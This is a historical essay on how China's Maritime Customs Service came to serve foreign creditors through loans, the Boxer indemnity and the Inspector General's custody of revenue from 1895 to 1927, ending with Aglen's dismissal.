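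Until 1866 two-fifths of the customs revenue went to Britain and France for the indemnities. After the last instalment Beijing kept that two-fifths and left the rest mostly to the provinces, which spent it under the court's orders. Horowitz writes that customs revenue paid for much of "self-strengthening", the programme of arsenals, shipyards and schools through which Qing officials hoped to match Western arms. The Jiangnan Arsenal at Shanghai received a tenth of that port's duties from 1867 and later a fifth. The navy yard at Fuzhou received a monthly sum from the local customs. The revenue also secured foreign loans, which were limited in size in these decades. One helped fund General Zuo Zongtang's reconquest of Xinjiang from Muslim rebels. The foreign staff had no authority over any of this spending.

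The court almost never used its right to choose the Inspector General after 1863, because Hart stayed in the post. It nearly had to choose a successor in 1885, when the British government appointed Hart its minister to China. He accepted at first and hoped that his brother James would take over the customs. When other candidates came forward, Hart gave up the legation and kept his post. He was still Inspector General in 1894, when China went to war with Japan, a war that would force it to borrow on a much larger scale.

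| Power | Holder in 1894 | Change since late 1854 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the tariff | The treaties; China still needed the powers' consent | New rates from 1858; opium lijin added to the duty in 1887 |
| Assessing the duty | Foreign commissioners under the Inspector General | From Shanghai alone to every treaty port |
| Holding the money | Chinese customs banks, for the superintendents | None; the Inspector General held only his grant, tonnage dues and a share of fines |
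| Deciding its use | The court, and provincial officials under its orders | Two-fifths went to Britain and France until 1866 |
| Appointing the head | The Zongli Yamen | One Inspector General in place of three inspectors whom the consuls nominated |

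## How loans and indemnities pledged the revenue to foreign creditors, 1895–1911

After losing its war with Japan, China agreed in the Treaty of Shimonoseki in the spring of 1895 to pay an indemnity of 200 million taels, about nine times the duties that the Customs Service had assessed in 1894. Half was due within a year. The rest was due over six more years at 5 percent interest, but Japan would cancel the interest if China paid everything within three years. Japanese troops would occupy the port of Weihaiwei, with China paying a quarter of the cost, until China had paid in full or pledged its customs revenue as security for the balance. China soon owed another 30 million taels, because Russia, France and Germany made Japan return the Liaodong peninsula and Japan charged for it. The court could not raise this money at home, so it borrowed in Europe.

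### What a pledge gives the lender

A government that pledges a revenue to a lender promises to repay the loan from that source of income before spending any of it. A government that borrows on its general credit promises only to repay from whatever money it has. Suppose the customs yield 20 million taels, one lender has first call on 5 million, and a later lender has second call on 6 million. The government keeps the remaining 9 million, the customs surplus. If the yield falls to 10 million, the earlier lender still gets 5 million, the later one is 1 million short, and the government gets nothing.

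Lenders repaid from customs revenue care who runs the custom houses. While revenue far exceeds the debt payments, the government bears any losses from fraud or mismanagement. Once the payments take most of the revenue, the lenders start to bear losses too, which gives them a reason to object if the government wants to change the staff.

Overlach's *Foreign Financial Control in China* (1919) described "control" over a loan as the pledge of a particular revenue, together with supervision or management of that revenue on the lender's behalf. In a railway loan, the lenders had to negotiate for supervision, usually through a share in running the line. At the customs, foreigners employed by China had already been assessing duties for China's own purposes for forty years, so the lenders needed only a promise that China would not change the customs administration.

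China had pledged customs revenue before, but for much smaller loans. In 1874, for example, it borrowed £627,675 at 8 percent from the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank. Each of the three loans that paid the indemnity to Japan was about 25 times as large.

| Loan | Lenders | Sum | Interest | Term | Paid to China per £100 of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1895 | French and Russian banks | 400 million francs (£15.8 million) | 4% | 36 years | about £94 |
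| 1896 | Hongkong and Shanghai Bank; Deutsch-Asiatische Bank | £16 million | 5% | 36 years | £94 |
| 1898 | The same two banks | £16 million | 4.5% | 45 years | £83 |

### The loans of 1895 and 1896

China signed the Franco-Russian loan in July 1895. *The Chinese Loan*, in the Auckland Star (1895), reported that it would be the first charge on the customs duties. The Russian government also guaranteed the loan. *The Chinese Loan*, in the Otago Daily Times (1895), reprinted terms from The Times of London under which the Russian treasury would send the bankers the money at once if China failed to provide it before a payment date. Investors were therefore lending on Russia's credit as well as China's, which helps to explain the low interest rate. They applied for five times the Russian portion and fifteen times the Paris portion.

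The Times thought the guarantee a dangerous precedent because it gave Russia a financial hold over China that would be hard to escape. If Russia had paid China's creditors, it would have become a creditor itself, with a claim on the customs. China also declared to Russia that it would grant no foreign power the right to supervise or administer any of its revenues, and that if it ever did, Russia would have the same right. This extended the most-favoured-nation clause to financial control.

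British and German bankers lent China the next £16 million in March 1896. They had no government guarantee and relied on the customs revenue, on which the 1895 loan had first claim. They were also protected by a Chinese undertaking. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that China had undertaken in the loans of 1896 and 1898 that the administration of the Maritime Customs would "remain as then constituted" while the loans ran (Hansard, 1906). The 1896 loan would run until 1932 and the 1898 loan until 1943.

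In 1863 the court had dismissed Lay at a few weeks' notice, and it had been free to dismiss the whole foreign staff and return to Chinese superintendents. After 1896 it could still dismiss an Inspector General, but abolishing his office would break a contract with bondholders in London and Berlin. The undertaking was also vague, because "as then constituted" might cover the foreign staff, the Inspector General's power over them, or the ministry to which he reported. In 1906 China tested whether it covered the ministry.

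### The 1898 loan and the British Inspector General

In late 1897 China still owed Japan a large part of the indemnity, and the interest would be cancelled if it paid by 8 May 1898. Russia and Britain competed to lend it the money. By several accounts, Russia also wanted a Russian to succeed Hart, who was 62. In January a newspaper report, *A Big Loan* (1898), quoted a German paper's claim that China was seeking £16 million in London on the security of its land tax, and that Britain wanted a British nominee to succeed Hart whenever he retired. *Foreign*, in the Manawatu Herald (1898), listed other reported British terms: China would promise the Yangtze valley to no other power, allow a railway from Burma into Yunnan, and put certain revenues under the Customs if it defaulted. According to the paper, the Chinese thought the proposals advantageous but feared that France and Russia would object.

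China turned down both governments and borrowed from the two banks again, on worse terms than in 1896. It received £13.3 million for a debt of £16 million, so the effective interest rate was closer to 5.4 percent than the nominal 4.5. Over 45 years it would repay about £37.6 million. The 1895 and 1896 loans already took more than half of the customs duties at the 1898 exchange rate, so the lenders wanted more security. China therefore also pledged five million taels a year of lijin, a tax the provinces had created to pay their own armies, from several districts along the Yangtze and in Zhejiang. It placed those collections under the Inspector General, but in practice provincial officials mostly went on collecting the tax and handed over the money.

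Britain had lost the loan, but it got its promise about the Inspector General. Rockhill (1904), in *Treaties and Conventions with or concerning China and Korea, 1894-1904*, prints the two notes that the Zongli Yamen sent to Sir Claude MacDonald, the British minister. MacDonald had told the Yamen on 17 January that his government considered it vital to British commerce that future Inspectors General be British, as Hart was. The Yamen agreed on 10 February because, it said, British merchants paid nearly 80 percent of the duties from foreign countries. Hart would recommend an Englishman of equal ability, and the Yamen would appoint him after making its own inquiry.

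Three days later the Yamen stated the limit more plainly in a second note. If another country's trade at the Chinese ports ever exceeded Britain's, China would not be bound to employ an Englishman. The British Foreign Office announced the promise that month, together with a pledge on the Yangtze valley. *China*, in the Manawatu Herald (1898), reports that the press regarded the outcome as a victory for Lord Salisbury, the prime minister.

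The notes of 1898 fixed the nationality of the Inspector General but left the choice of person to Hart and the Yamen, so Britain gained less than the press thought. London did not recover the right of nomination that its consuls had lost in 1858. The promise would also lapse if the trade figures changed, and the Customs Service compiled those figures. Still, the notes set the first formal limit on China's power of appointment since 1858, and a foreign government had obtained it in its own commercial interest.

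Horowitz writes that the British minister named the candidates he preferred to succeed Hart, and that Hart, who disliked the process, undermined possible successors. Hart was an ally of British diplomats, but he resisted their advice because he wanted the Service to be Chinese and himself to be irreplaceable.

### The Boxer indemnity

In June 1900 the Qing court sided with the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement in north China whose members were killing missionaries and Chinese Christians. Boxers and imperial troops besieged the foreign legations in Beijing for eight weeks, trapping Hart and Robert Bredon, his deputy and brother-in-law. The Service's headquarters archive burned. Outside Beijing, people assumed Hart was dead, and Horowitz describes wild politicking over who would control the Service. In August an army from eight countries took the capital.

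In a note of December 1900, the powers demanded indemnities, along with financial measures "acceptable to the Powers" to guarantee their payment and the service of the loans. By May 1901 the powers had totaled their claims for military expenses and losses at 450 million taels, equal to fifteen to twenty years of customs revenue.

The letters that Rockhill prints show how little room the Chinese negotiators had. Prince Qing and Li Hongzhang first offered 15 million taels a year, in monthly payments of 1.25 million, for thirty years. The powers pointed out that this total of 450 million left out interest. The two men replied that the court accepted interest at 4 percent but that China's resources were too limited to pay more than 15 million a year. Interest on 450 million at 4 percent is 18 million a year, so these payments would never have reduced the debt if interest had been paid first.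 The negotiators therefore proposed to pay off the capital over thirty years, with interest charged only on what remained, and to pay the accumulated interest afterwards. If the unpaid interest bore no interest itself, it would have come to 279 million taels, and China would have finished after nearly 49 years, having paid 729 million. They also proposed that the Customs Service handle the payments, which suggests that they regarded it as a Chinese office they could rely on.

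The powers insisted on an ordinary loan schedule. Under the final protocol of 7 September 1901, China owed the 450 million taels in gold, at fixed rates for each currency (three shillings, or £0.15, per tael for British creditors), with 4 percent interest until 1940. It was to pay 18.8 million taels a year at first, rising in steps to 35.4 million from 1932. Only about 830,000 taels of the first year's payment went towards the capital. The scheduled payments totalled 982 million taels.

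China pledged three revenues for the Boxer indemnity of 1901: what remained of the maritime customs after the earlier loans, including the extra yield from a higher tariff on imports; the native customs at the treaty ports; and the salt tax, apart from the portion already pledged elsewhere. The Chinese authorities were to pay the proceeds every month to a commission of bankers at Shanghai, on which each power had a delegate.

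The Boxer Protocol of 1901 put the native customs at the open ports under the Customs Service. These were the old Chinese custom houses, which taxed junks and the coastal and river trade they carried. In practice the transfer covered stations within 50 li (about 25 kilometres) of a port, and Hart took them over in November 1901. Until then his staff had dealt mainly with foreign-style shipping and with merchants whom treaties protected. Foreign commissioners were now also responsible for taxes that Chinese boatmen paid on Chinese goods moving between Chinese towns. The stations brought in only a few million taels a year. Horowitz notes that the new work, on top of the national postal service Hart had been building since 1896, put more strain on an organisation already short of resources.

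Prices had risen so much since 1858 that by 1900 the fixed duties on imports were probably closer to 3 percent of value than to the intended 5. The protocol raised them to an "effective" 5 percent. Negotiators set each new fixed duty at 5 percent of the import's average landed value in 1897–1899, less duty and expenses. They also taxed many goods that had been free. Champagne, which the 1858 rules had exempted as foreign household stores, was now charged 0.65 tael a case. Rice, cereals, flour and bullion stayed free.

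Foreign governments had kept import duties low for two generations because their own merchants paid the duties. They agreed to an increase in 1901 because they would receive the proceeds. The gain did not last because the new duties, like the old ones, were fixed sums. A duty of half a tael on cloth worth 10 taels was 5 percent, but if the price rose to 12.5 taels, the same duty would be only 4 percent. In a commercial treaty of September 1902, Britain agreed that China could charge up to 12.5 percent on imports if it abolished lijin, provided that the other treaty powers accepted the same terms. Too few did, and the 1902 rates stayed in force until after the dynasty fell.

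The rules attached to the new tariff also weakened the Service's control over how goods were valued. The duty on unlisted goods was 5 percent of their market value after an allowance for duty and charges, so goods selling for 112 taels were valued at 100 and owed 5. If an importer and the customs disagreed on the value, a board of three decided by majority: a customs official, a merchant chosen by the importer's consul, and a merchant of another nationality chosen by the senior consul. Two foreign merchants could therefore overrule the customs. But if the board found the true value at least 20 percent higher than the importer had declared, the customs could charge him an extra duty of four times the amount he had tried to evade.

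### The account for 1902

The Service assessed about 30 million taels in 1902, a record. China repaid each of the three large loans in equal yearly payments. For a debt *P* at interest rate *r* over *n* years, each payment is *Pr* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). Using the terms in the table above, this gives about £837,000 a year for the 1895 loan, £967,000 for the 1896 loan and £835,000 for the 1898 loan, or £2.64 million together.

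China owed this in gold but collected its duties in silver, whose price was falling. A tael bought about £0.16 in 1895 and only £0.13 in 1902. At the 1902 rate the three loans cost around 20 million taels a year, a quarter more than the 16 million or so they would have cost at the 1895 rate.

| Customs revenue and the claims on it, 1902 | Million taels |
|---|---|
| Duties assessed | 30.0 |
| The three loans of 1895–1898 | 20.3 |
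| Smaller loans of 1894–1895 (estimate) | about 5 |
| Grant to the Customs Service | about 3.2 |
| Left over | about 1.5 |
| Boxer indemnity due | 18.8 at the protocol's rate; 21.7 at the market rate |

The estimate for the smaller loans could be off by a million taels either way without changing the result. The earlier debts and the cost of the Service used up nearly all the duties, and the indemnity had a legal claim on the rest. The court and the provinces had been able to spend most of the 22.5 million taels of customs revenue in 1894, but by 1902 there was no surplus left for them.

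Customs revenue therefore could not have covered the Boxer indemnity. The court divided most of the indemnity among the provinces, which raised their quotas through surcharges on land, salt and goods in transit. Meanwhile, the provinces had lost much of the customs money that used to pay for their arsenals and troops. Among the creditors, the bondholders of the 1890s worried most about the custom houses, but they were quite safe. As long as their three large loans were paid ahead of everything else, duties could have fallen by about a third before payments fell short.

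China and its creditors also disagreed about who should bear the loss as silver fell in value. China paid the indemnity in taels at the exchange rate set in the protocol, but the powers said it owed gold. In 1905 China gave way and paid eight million taels to settle the arrears, borrowing another £1 million towards the payment.

### The Qing reply

In these years the court began reforms that included new ministries and extended to the Customs Service. An edict of 9 May 1906 moved the Service from the foreign ministry, the successor to the Zongli Yamen, to a new Bureau of Revenue (Shuiwuchu), which was to supervise all customs staff, Chinese and foreign. Tang Shaoyi, one of the bureau's two heads, had studied in the United States and could read the Service's English papers himself, which few of Hart's earlier superiors could have done.

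Officially, the Service was transferred to the bureau because a revenue office belonged with the rest of the revenue administration. Horowitz calls the move clearly political, an attempt to reduce the Service's influence. Hart had been close to diplomacy and the ministers who conducted it while he reported to the office that dealt with the foreign legations, but under the bureau he was a tax official. The government went ahead despite protests from foreign diplomats. Hart kept quiet, and the transfer went smoothly.

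The protests were based on the undertaking in the loans. In the House of Commons that October, H. H. Marks asked whether China was observing the conditions of 1896 and 1898. Grey answered that moving the customs from one department to another did not necessarily imply more than a change of form, and that so far it had made no difference to Hart's administration. On this reading, the loans protected the way the Service worked but left China free to decide which ministry oversaw it. Grey did not say what would happen if the new ministry gave orders that Hart disliked. The Qing had found that they could change which ministry oversaw the Service with little consequence, provided that they left the custom houses alone.

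Qing officials also pressed their complaint that Hart had kept Chinese out of the "indoor staff", the commissioners and assistants who ran the offices. He could no longer plead a shortage of linguists, partly because a government college he had helped to build up had been teaching foreign languages in Beijing since the 1860s. The bureau opened a Customs College in 1908 to train Chinese staff, but its graduates could not become commissioners unless the Inspector General promoted them. The foreign creditors would have regarded his control of promotion as part of the Service "as then constituted".

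The post office had grown up inside the Service under Hart and also employed foreigners in its senior posts, but China had not pledged postal receipts against any loan. In May 1911 the government moved it from the Service to the Ministry of Posts and Communications. The government did not attempt a similar transfer of the customs, although they had the same Chinese employer and much the same kind of staff.

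Hart went on leave in 1908 and never came back. Bredon took charge for two years, and in 1910 the bureau appointed Francis Aglen, a Briton who was Hart's protégé and the son of one of his friends in Ireland. It made him Acting Inspector General in 1911, while Hart kept the title in England. This was the first time since 1863 that China had chosen the head of the Service, and its 1898 promise limited the choice to a Briton.

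### The five powers in mid-1911

| Power | Holder in mid-1911 | Change since 1894 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the tariff | The treaties; China still needed the powers' consent | Import duties raised to a real 5 percent in 1902, to help pay the indemnity |
| Assessing the duty | Foreign commissioners under the Inspector General | Native customs near the treaty ports added; merchants could decide disputes over value |
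| Holding the money | Chinese customs banks, for the superintendents | None in custody; the superintendents now had debt payments to forward |
| Deciding its use | Loan contracts and the 1901 protocol, then the court | Foreign creditors had first call on nearly all of it |
| Appointing the head | The Bureau of Revenue | The Inspector General had to be British while British trade led |

Foreign claims on the customs revenue had grown, but Chinese officials still held the money until it was paid out. Merchants paid their duties at Chinese banks, and the customs superintendents sent what the debts required to the Shanghai Taotai, who paid the foreign banks. Until the payments were due, he could lend the silver to the city's Chinese banks and keep the interest. In the summer of 1910 a boom in rubber shares collapsed at Shanghai, and several of those banks failed. The Taotai, Cai Naihuang, had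 public money in them and had to ask Beijing for help to meet the next indemnity payment. The court dismissed him that autumn. The foreign creditors were paid, but they had learned that the Inspector General's office could not tell them where the money was before it reached them.

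## How the Inspector General came to hold the money, 1911–1927

On 10 October 1911 soldiers mutinied at Wuchang, across the Yangtze from the treaty port of Hankou, and within two months most of the provinces had declared independence from the Qing. Hart had died three weeks before the mutiny, and Aglen succeeded him as Inspector General on 25 October. By then revolutionaries held the cities around several custom houses.

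The revolutionaries let the foreign commissioners go on assessing duties. But the silver collected at each port lay in a Chinese bank, controlled by the superintendent of customs, a Qing official who had either fled or now answered to a new provincial government with an army to pay. The Shanghai Taotai, who forwarded the debt payments, lost his authority when revolutionaries took the city in early November. The creditors could no longer count on any official to send them the money.

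### Aglen takes the duties

Aglen told his commissioners to take charge of the duties themselves and deposit them in foreign banks, in accounts under his control. In 1910, merchants at Hankou paid their duties to the superintendent's bank, and the commissioner knew only that they had paid. In 1912, they paid into an account that the commissioner controlled, and he sent the money to Shanghai for the Inspector General.

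Both sides in the revolution accepted this arrangement, which kept the money from their enemy as well as from themselves. The Qing government preferred that duties from a rebel port go to Aglen's account rather than a rebel treasury. The revolutionaries had promised to honour the dynasty's debts. Foreign gunboats lay in the Yangtze, and a default on the loans was the most likely reason for the powers to intervene. Horowitz writes that a "desperate" Beijing government backed Aglen as he agreed with the foreign representatives to keep the Service a single organisation whatever happened politically.

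The foreign ministers and the Qing foreign ministry settled the terms on 30 January 1912, two weeks before the emperor abdicated. They created a commission of bankers at Shanghai to rank the debts. Its members came from the banks that had issued the loans of the 1890s and those that received the Boxer indemnity. Every week Aglen was to send the net revenue of all the ports to Shanghai and divide it equally among the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank, the Deutsch-Asiatische Bank and the Russo-Asiatic Bank. He would then pay the debts from these accounts in the order the commission set, and give it regular statements of what he had collected.

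Customs revenue went first to the costs of the Service and of collecting and banking the duties. It then went to the foreign loans from before 1900, in order of seniority, then to the Boxer indemnity, and then to later borrowing with a claim on the customs. Anything left was the customs surplus.

The arrangement was meant to last only until the Chinese government could resume the payments itself, but it lasted more than fifteen years after the fall of the dynasty that had agreed to it. Horowitz's description relies on a study of the revenue by Stanley Wright, a Service officer, which the Service published and had reissued by 1927. Wright had access to the accounts, but he was describing his employer's conduct.

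Custody of the revenue also changed the Inspector General's position inside the government. Hart had run the Service on a fixed grant from the Yamen, but Aglen held the revenue and paid the Service's expenses from it before anything else. He raised the salaries of the indoor staff, set aside more money for buildings and maintenance, and eventually gave his employees the pension scheme they had long wanted. Like Hart, he did not recruit or promote Chinese to positions of authority.

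The Chinese banks at Shanghai suffered the most direct loss, because the Taotai could no longer lend them the money held for debt payments until it was due. Foreign banks now had the use of that silver.

### Where the surplus came from

For the first few years the question of what to do with a surplus hardly arose. In 1912 customs revenue covered payments on the old loans but not the indemnity. China cleared the arrears in 1913 with the Reorganisation Loan, a new foreign loan of £25 million secured mainly on the salt tax.

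The First World War then made the gold debts much cheaper to pay, because wartime demand for silver raised its price. A tael bought about £0.13 in 1915 and about £0.32 in 1919. The three large loans of 1895–1898 cost a constant £2.64 million a year, or about 20 million taels in 1915 but only about 8 million in 1919. Over the same years, duties rose from about 37 million taels to 46 million. China declared war on Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1917 and stopped paying their shares of the Boxer indemnity. The Allies let it postpone most of the rest for five years.

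From 1917, Aglen held money that was not needed to pay foreign creditors. It belonged to China, but the foreign ministers in Beijing maintained that he could release it only with their consent, since they had to be satisfied that enough remained to cover the debts. The 1912 agreement had dealt with a shortage, and applying it to a surplus gave a committee of diplomats a say in the Chinese state's ordinary spending.

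The Inspector General's hold on the customs surplus could be humiliating for the Chinese government. In April 1923 a member of the House of Commons asked about a report that Wellington Koo, the Chinese foreign minister, had requested some £320,000 of the surplus to pay the overdue salaries and expenses of China's legations abroad. According to Hansard (1923), the British government's spokesman knew of the request only from the newspapers.

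### Which government received it

Yuan Shikai, the Qing official who had negotiated the abdication, became the republic's first effective president. In 1913 he turned against the elected parliament and made himself dictator. Aglen supported him strongly and helped finance his government through the transition. Yuan tried to make himself emperor in 1915, but his own generals rebelled, and he died in June 1916. For the next twelve years rival armies fought over Beijing, and whoever held the city had little authority in the provinces.

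Aglen kept reporting to Beijing, following the foreign governments, which recognised whatever cabinet sat there as the government of China. A general who captured the capital therefore gained, through its cabinet, a claim on duties paid at ports hundreds of miles outside his control. Capturing a port such as Canton did not give a general the duties paid there.

Aglen and the diplomats decided what a cabinet could do with the one large revenue that the generals had not seized. Armies still determined who ruled China, and the surplus was small next to what they took for themselves in land tax, transit taxes and requisitions.

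### The domestic bonds

Much of that power came through Chinese investors. In 1914 Yuan's government opened a bureau to sell bonds at home and gave Aglen a senior post in it, with control of the money for repayment. Earlier attempts to borrow from the public had gone badly, but investors oversubscribed the 1914 issue.

Yuan's successors borrowed without that discipline, and by 1920 many of their bonds were trading at a fraction of their face value. Chinese banks, which held many of the bonds, pressed for a settlement. In March 1921 the government put the main issues under a single fund and appointed Aglen to manage it. Holders of about 136 million dollars of one issue and 34 million of another exchanged them for new bonds at 40 percent of face value, which cut the debt from 170 million dollars to 68 million. Aglen was to pay the interest and principal from the customs surplus. If the surplus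 fell short, he could draw up to 14 million dollars a year from the salt tax and 10 million from taxes on wine and tobacco.

According to the rival government at Canton, these last two sources provided money only seven or eight times, so the customs surplus had to cover nearly all of the payments, and it did. In November 1921, by contrast, Beijing defaulted on 5.5 million dollars that it owed to a Chicago bank and had secured on the wine and tobacco taxes. The same cabinet met one obligation and defaulted on the other in the same year, and the main difference was that Aglen held the money for the first.

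The economic historian Ma (2016), in *The Rise of a Financial Revolution in Republican China in 1900-1937*, argues that reliable repayment of government bonds laid the institutional foundation for modern Chinese banks, a working market in public debt and a growing supply of trustworthy banknotes, even as the country was breaking up. Ma treats this as a case of credible commitment, a promise that the borrower cannot easily break later, since Beijing did not hold the fund and so could not raid it.

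Aglen's promise was also easier to keep than the original one, because the bondholders had already given up three-fifths of the face value. Those who had bought at a deep discount lost less than that suggests. The Canton government complained that a few banks and speculators owned many of the bonds, and said openly that Beijing had spent some of the borrowed money on war against the south. Both points are compatible with Ma's, since a sound bond market can finance a civil war.

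By the early 1920s, Chinese bankers had joined the foreign bondholders in wanting Aglen to keep control of the customs revenue. Critics in Beijing said he had more power over the country's finances than the finance minister.

### Canton's claim, September 1923

Sun Yat-sen, the leader of the Nationalist Party, headed a rival government at Canton. The south had received 13.7 percent of the surplus in six instalments, which ended in March 1920 when the southern government broke up. After Sun's supporters regained Canton that autumn, Aglen and the foreign ministers were ready to resume the payments, but a despatch from Washington arrived at the last moment, and the money went to Beijing.

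On 5 September 1923 C. C. Wu, who ran Sun's foreign affairs department, made the claim again. His text survives in *The Minister in China (Schurman) to the Secretary of State*, a report to Washington from Jacob Gould Schurman, the American minister in Beijing. Wu argued mainly that the surplus paid Beijing's past debts, which freed other revenue for the northern armies attacking the south. The southern provinces, he said, were thus paying for the war against them and then had to raise as much again to defend themselves.

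Wu expected two objections. The first was that Beijing was the recognised government. He replied that it was merely a faction that happened to occupy the old capital's offices and archives, and that recognising it was a "diplomatic fiction". The second objection was that no surplus remained, because Beijing had pledged it to the domestic bonds in 1921. Wu answered that Beijing could pledge its own share but not the south's, and that enough would remain for the bonds if Beijing paid in the salt, wine and tobacco money it had promised.

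He listed what the south would do with its share: roads, schools, river works, currency reform, silk farming, a campaign against pirates and improvements to Canton, at a total cost of 12.9 million dollars. The Customs Service collected about 99 million dollars in duties across China that year. A 13.7 percent share of the surplus alone could not have come close to 12.9 million, so the plan must have relied on arrears or optimistic estimates.

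James Jamieson, the British consul general at Canton, saw a weaker point in the claim. Sun's government controlled a large part of Guangdong province but not all of it, and the neighbouring provinces in whose name Wu wrote would not agree to its spending their money. Jamieson thought Canton could at most ask for a share in proportion to the duties paid at the ports it held.

Jamieson also passed on a threat. If Canton got nothing, some of Sun's colleagues wanted to declare it a free port. Foreign goods would land duty-free, leaving the custom house nothing to collect, and the government would tax them at whatever rate it liked once a Chinese merchant had bought them. Jamieson feared that other provinces would copy this and that the Service would disintegrate. The acting Swedish consul, an engineer working on the province's rivers, told Schurman that gunboats could not enforce the duties against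 smuggling and passive resistance.

Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, was unmoved, replying that the diplomats handled the surplus "only as trustees for the recognized Government of China". In *The Secretary of State to the Minister in China (Schurman)*, he added that a free port would subvert the treaty basis of foreign trade. But the trustees also decided which government to recognise, and three years earlier they had let Canton draw a share of the surplus.

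Schurman's reasoning was more openly political. He recommended taking no action on the claim for the moment and appealing to the Chinese people to unite. He thought delay might also give the ministers leverage over Beijing, which they were pressing for redress after bandits kidnapped foreign passengers from a train at Lincheng that May. He also noted that Chen Jiongming, a general who had driven Sun out of Canton in 1922, might return to power. The thesis *American Policy and the Canton Government, 1921-1925* (1984) attributes Sun's failure to win American support both to officials' prejudice against him and to Washington's attachment to Beijing. It finds that the United States had favoured Chen's revolt.

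### The warships, December 1923

By the beginning of December Sun had dropped the free-port plan and returned to the older idea of seizing the custom house. On 1 December the diplomats in Beijing sent him a warning. They had considered blockading the port but gave this up when the free-port threat receded, and they did not want to begin by landing marines. The British, French and Italian ministers favoured a show of warships. On 4 December Schurman's legation counted nine warships at Canton: four British, two French, two American and one Japanese.

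The American ships did not yet have orders to join the demonstration. Schurman urged Washington to take part, for reasons that had little to do with the customs. He wrote that if the Americans stayed out, Sun might conclude that they sympathised with his claim. The next day he added that staying out would make the United States look content to play a subordinate role to Britain, France, Italy and Japan.

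Sun's reply to the diplomats, forwarded by Schurman, reached Washington on 8 December. The Maritime Customs, he wrote, "is first and last a Chinese Government service", so in each port it had to obey the government in control there. Hart had told his officers almost the same thing in 1864, but at a time when there was only one Chinese government to obey. Sun also repeated that southern duties were indirectly paying for one northern expedition after another against the south.

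On 10 December the American consul general at Canton, his British and French colleagues and the American naval commander agreed that they should not let Sun take the building. The British consul general already had a plan from some years before. A warship would anchor in front of the custom house, and if Sun's men tried to force their way in, the powers would land marines and occupy it. The staff would move the archives and funds to the French concession on Shamian, the foreign island at Canton, and keep working there. Secretary of State Hughes agreed but asked the president for approval first, since American forces might have to fight. His letter, *The Secretary of State to President Coolidge* (1923), also quotes the consul general's guess that Sun would probably not use force, and would use propaganda, a boycott or a strike instead.

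That guess proved right, and Sun did not storm the custom house. On 20 December Press Association's *Britain and China* reported placards in Canton calling for a boycott of the British and the Americans, and others urging people to unite to win the surplus. Sun telegraphed Ramsay MacDonald, the leader of the British Labour Party, that "nearly a score" of cruisers and gunboats were threatening his government and had landed soldiers at Shamian. He was seeking sympathy, and his count was about twice the legation's of 4 December, though more ships had arrived since then.

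The dispute resumed in October 1924. Howard (1924), the British ambassador in Washington, wrote in *The British Ambassador (Howard) to the Secretary of State* that Canton was again threatening to seize the custom house and declare a free port, and asked the Americans to help arrange another naval demonstration. The State Department was willing to cooperate as it had the year before, provided that the main powers acted together. Sun left for Beijing in November to negotiate with a new set of generals, and died there the following March.

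The ships kept the customs revenue at Canton in Aglen's custody, since he had no force of his own that could have kept Sun out. But they could protect little more than a building and an account. In June 1925 Canton began a sixteen-month strike and boycott against Hong Kong, which did British trade far more damage than losing one port's surplus would have done.

### The surtax and Aglen's dismissal

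The next conflict was with Beijing itself, over a tax that did not yet exist. At the Washington Conference of 1921–1922 the powers agreed that China could add a surtax, 2.5 percent of value on most imports, to the treaty tariff once a special conference had settled the conditions. On cloth worth 10,000 taels this would have raised the duty from 500 taels to 750. The special conference met in Beijing in October 1925 and broke up the following summer without settling the conditions.

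In October 1926, as their armies marched north under Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalists began to charge a 2.5 percent surtax at Canton on their own authority, using collectors from outside the Customs Service. In December the British government urged the other powers to let China have the surtaxes at once and without conditions.

Aglen had already begun to doubt that the powers would go on defending his office. In the mid-1920s a British official understood that Aglen meant to give way, to keep the Service collecting revenue, if the provinces, led by Canton, seized the surtaxes and the powers would not use force to stop them. Aglen now had to deal with two governments that each wanted the new tax. In January 1927 he travelled to Hankou, which the Nationalists had taken, to see their foreign minister, Eugene Chen.

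The Beijing cabinet had meanwhile ordered the surtax from 1 February and told the Service to collect it. Koo, whose legations had gone unpaid in 1923, headed the cabinet. Aglen refused, although Beijing was his employer. Not all the treaty powers had agreed to the surtax, and Japan opposed it. More urgently, if his commissioners collected a new tax for Beijing, the Nationalists could treat every custom house on the Yangtze as an enemy office and replace its staff, which might break up the Service.

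The cabinet dismissed Aglen on 31 January 1927. The British government protested at once, and Chinese bankers feared for the bonds he administered. Aglen was not reinstated, and Arthur Edwardes, whom he had chosen as his successor, took over as acting head.

The Beijing cabinet was in a better position than the Nationalists to dismiss Aglen. Horowitz still finds it surprising that Beijing did so, because the Nationalists had been the obvious threat. In 1923 the powers had sent warships against a government they did not recognise. They did recognise Beijing, which in 1927 was using a right of dismissal it had held since 1863, in a quarrel over a tax that Britain had just recommended. The 1898 notes obliged China to employ a British Inspector General, but not to keep Aglen in the post.

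### "Imperium in imperio"

In a passage that Horowitz quotes, Aglen divides the Service's history into three stages. At first it was "a purely Chinese institution". The loans from 1895 onwards made it a foreign interest as well, though the Chinese government's interest was still larger. After the indemnities, the direct collection of duties and the collapse of central control, it became an "imperium in imperio", a state within the state, "resting in the last resort not on the Government but on the foreign powers".

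The first stage is too simple, since consuls had nominated the original inspectors and an allied army was in Canton when Lay opened the custom house there. The third stage fits the events of 1923 very well, but it fails to explain Aglen's dismissal. Aglen was practically independent in matters of money, as he said, but he held the money by virtue of an office that the Chinese government could still take away. The foreign powers had protected his accounts against a rival government, but when the government he served dismissed him, they protested and let it happen.

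Horowitz concludes, much as Aglen did, that the Service in these years was still formally part of the Chinese government but now worked mainly as a debt collector for foreign financial interests. Hans van de Ven, who helped to organise the Service's archives in Nanjing before writing a history of it, argues by contrast that it helped to hold China together at critical moments. In *Hans van de Ven on the Chinese Maritime Customs Service*, a short essay about his book, he points out that the Service accounted for and delivered 30 to 50 percent of central revenue, and he counts keeping China's territory whole among its officers' aims.

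The salt tax offers some support for van de Ven. It too had foreign inspectors, from 1913, under the Reorganisation Loan. Jamieson recalled in 1923 that the southern government had seized the salt revenue despite the diplomats' protests and then introduced its own wine and tobacco tax, an example other provinces quickly followed. The customs duties were the one large revenue that still reached a national account, and they continued to fund payments on the foreign and domestic bonds secured on them. If each general had kept the duties of his own port, China would probably have lost its credit, along with the office that a later national government could use to tax trade.

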